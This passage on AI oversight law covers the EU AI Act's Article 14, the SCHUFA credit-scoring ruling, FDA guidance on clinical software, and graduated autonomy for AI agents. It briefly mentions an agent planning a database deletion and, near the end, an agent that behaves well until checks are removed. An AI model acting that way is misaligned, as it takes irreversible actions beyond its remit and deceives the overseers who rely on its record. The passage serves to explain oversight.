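Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse their output, and stop them. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

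Apart from that stricter case, Article 14 does not require a proposal-only design. A system that rejects job applicants by itself could comply if a trained person can understand and reverse the rejections. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

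In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice based a ruling instead on how much the person relies on the machine. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person, so the case depended on who had decided.

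The court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

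SCHUFA only sends a score, so it fits the definition of a proposal-only system, but the court treated the score as a decision because of what people did with it. Putting a person between the AI and the outcome may therefore not be enough to avoid the rules. Measurements of how often people defer to the system would be useful evidence in such a case, because if loan officers follow the score nearly every time, even when it is wrong, it is hard to say that they are making the decision.

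A US rule rewards developers for leaving the decision to a clinician. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision without analysing medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

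In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read this exemption narrowly. A program could qualify if it listed several suitable treatments, but not if it issued a single specific instruction. That puts the legal boundary between level 3 (a few options) and level 4 (one suggestion) on the condensed ten-level scale. Both levels are proposal-only, so the FDA was regulating how a proposal influences its reader as well as who carries it out.

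Under the narrow reading, a developer had a reason to pad the list with worse treatments when only one made sense. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This makes the clinician's ability to check the reasons for a recommendation more important than the number of options. The condition that clinicians can check those reasons is hard to meet with a language model, which can produce a clear explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

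None of these rules would stop the retailer from giving an agent its database login. Speeding up searches is not high-risk under the AI Act, and it involves no credit decisions or patients. Most coding agents do work that these rules don't cover, so the company decides how much review it wants.

### Autonomy in stages

Many safety researchers now accept that people can't approve every action an AI agent takes. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents states that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

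The contributors recommend graduated autonomy instead. People decide at set points, which depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. If the agent proves reliable, its developers and users can relax the approval requirements. The report cites a framework from Singapore's government that names four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes decisions
- irreversible actions
- behaviour that is out of the ordinary
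- limits that the user has set

In the database case, the second trigger would stop the agent before the deletion plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such checkpoints into a specification that separate software enforces, so the limits don't depend on the agent's restraint.

This is compatible with most of Article 14, which requires that people be able to override and stop a system but seldom requires them to approve each action. It fits less well with the SCHUFA ruling. If a lender's staff reviewed one application in twenty and software decided the rest, the other nineteen would still be automated decisions, however reliable the software had proved. The lender would need one of the law's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would generally have to let applicants contest the result with a person.

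Graduated autonomy also needs a standard for "reliable", and a clean record is weaker evidence than it appears. If an agent has completed n similar, independent actions without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 / n. After 1,000 clean actions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean actions, or 300 days at 100 a day. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model with one that has no record.

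The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way once people trust it. An agent that pursues the wrong goals while working exactly as its developers built it might behave well until the checks are removed, and the companion report doesn't cover such agents. Even with an honest agent, the actions in the record have to resemble the ones it will take next. If an agent has added 1,000 indexes without a fault, the engineer still knows almost nothing about whether to let it delete five years of orders.
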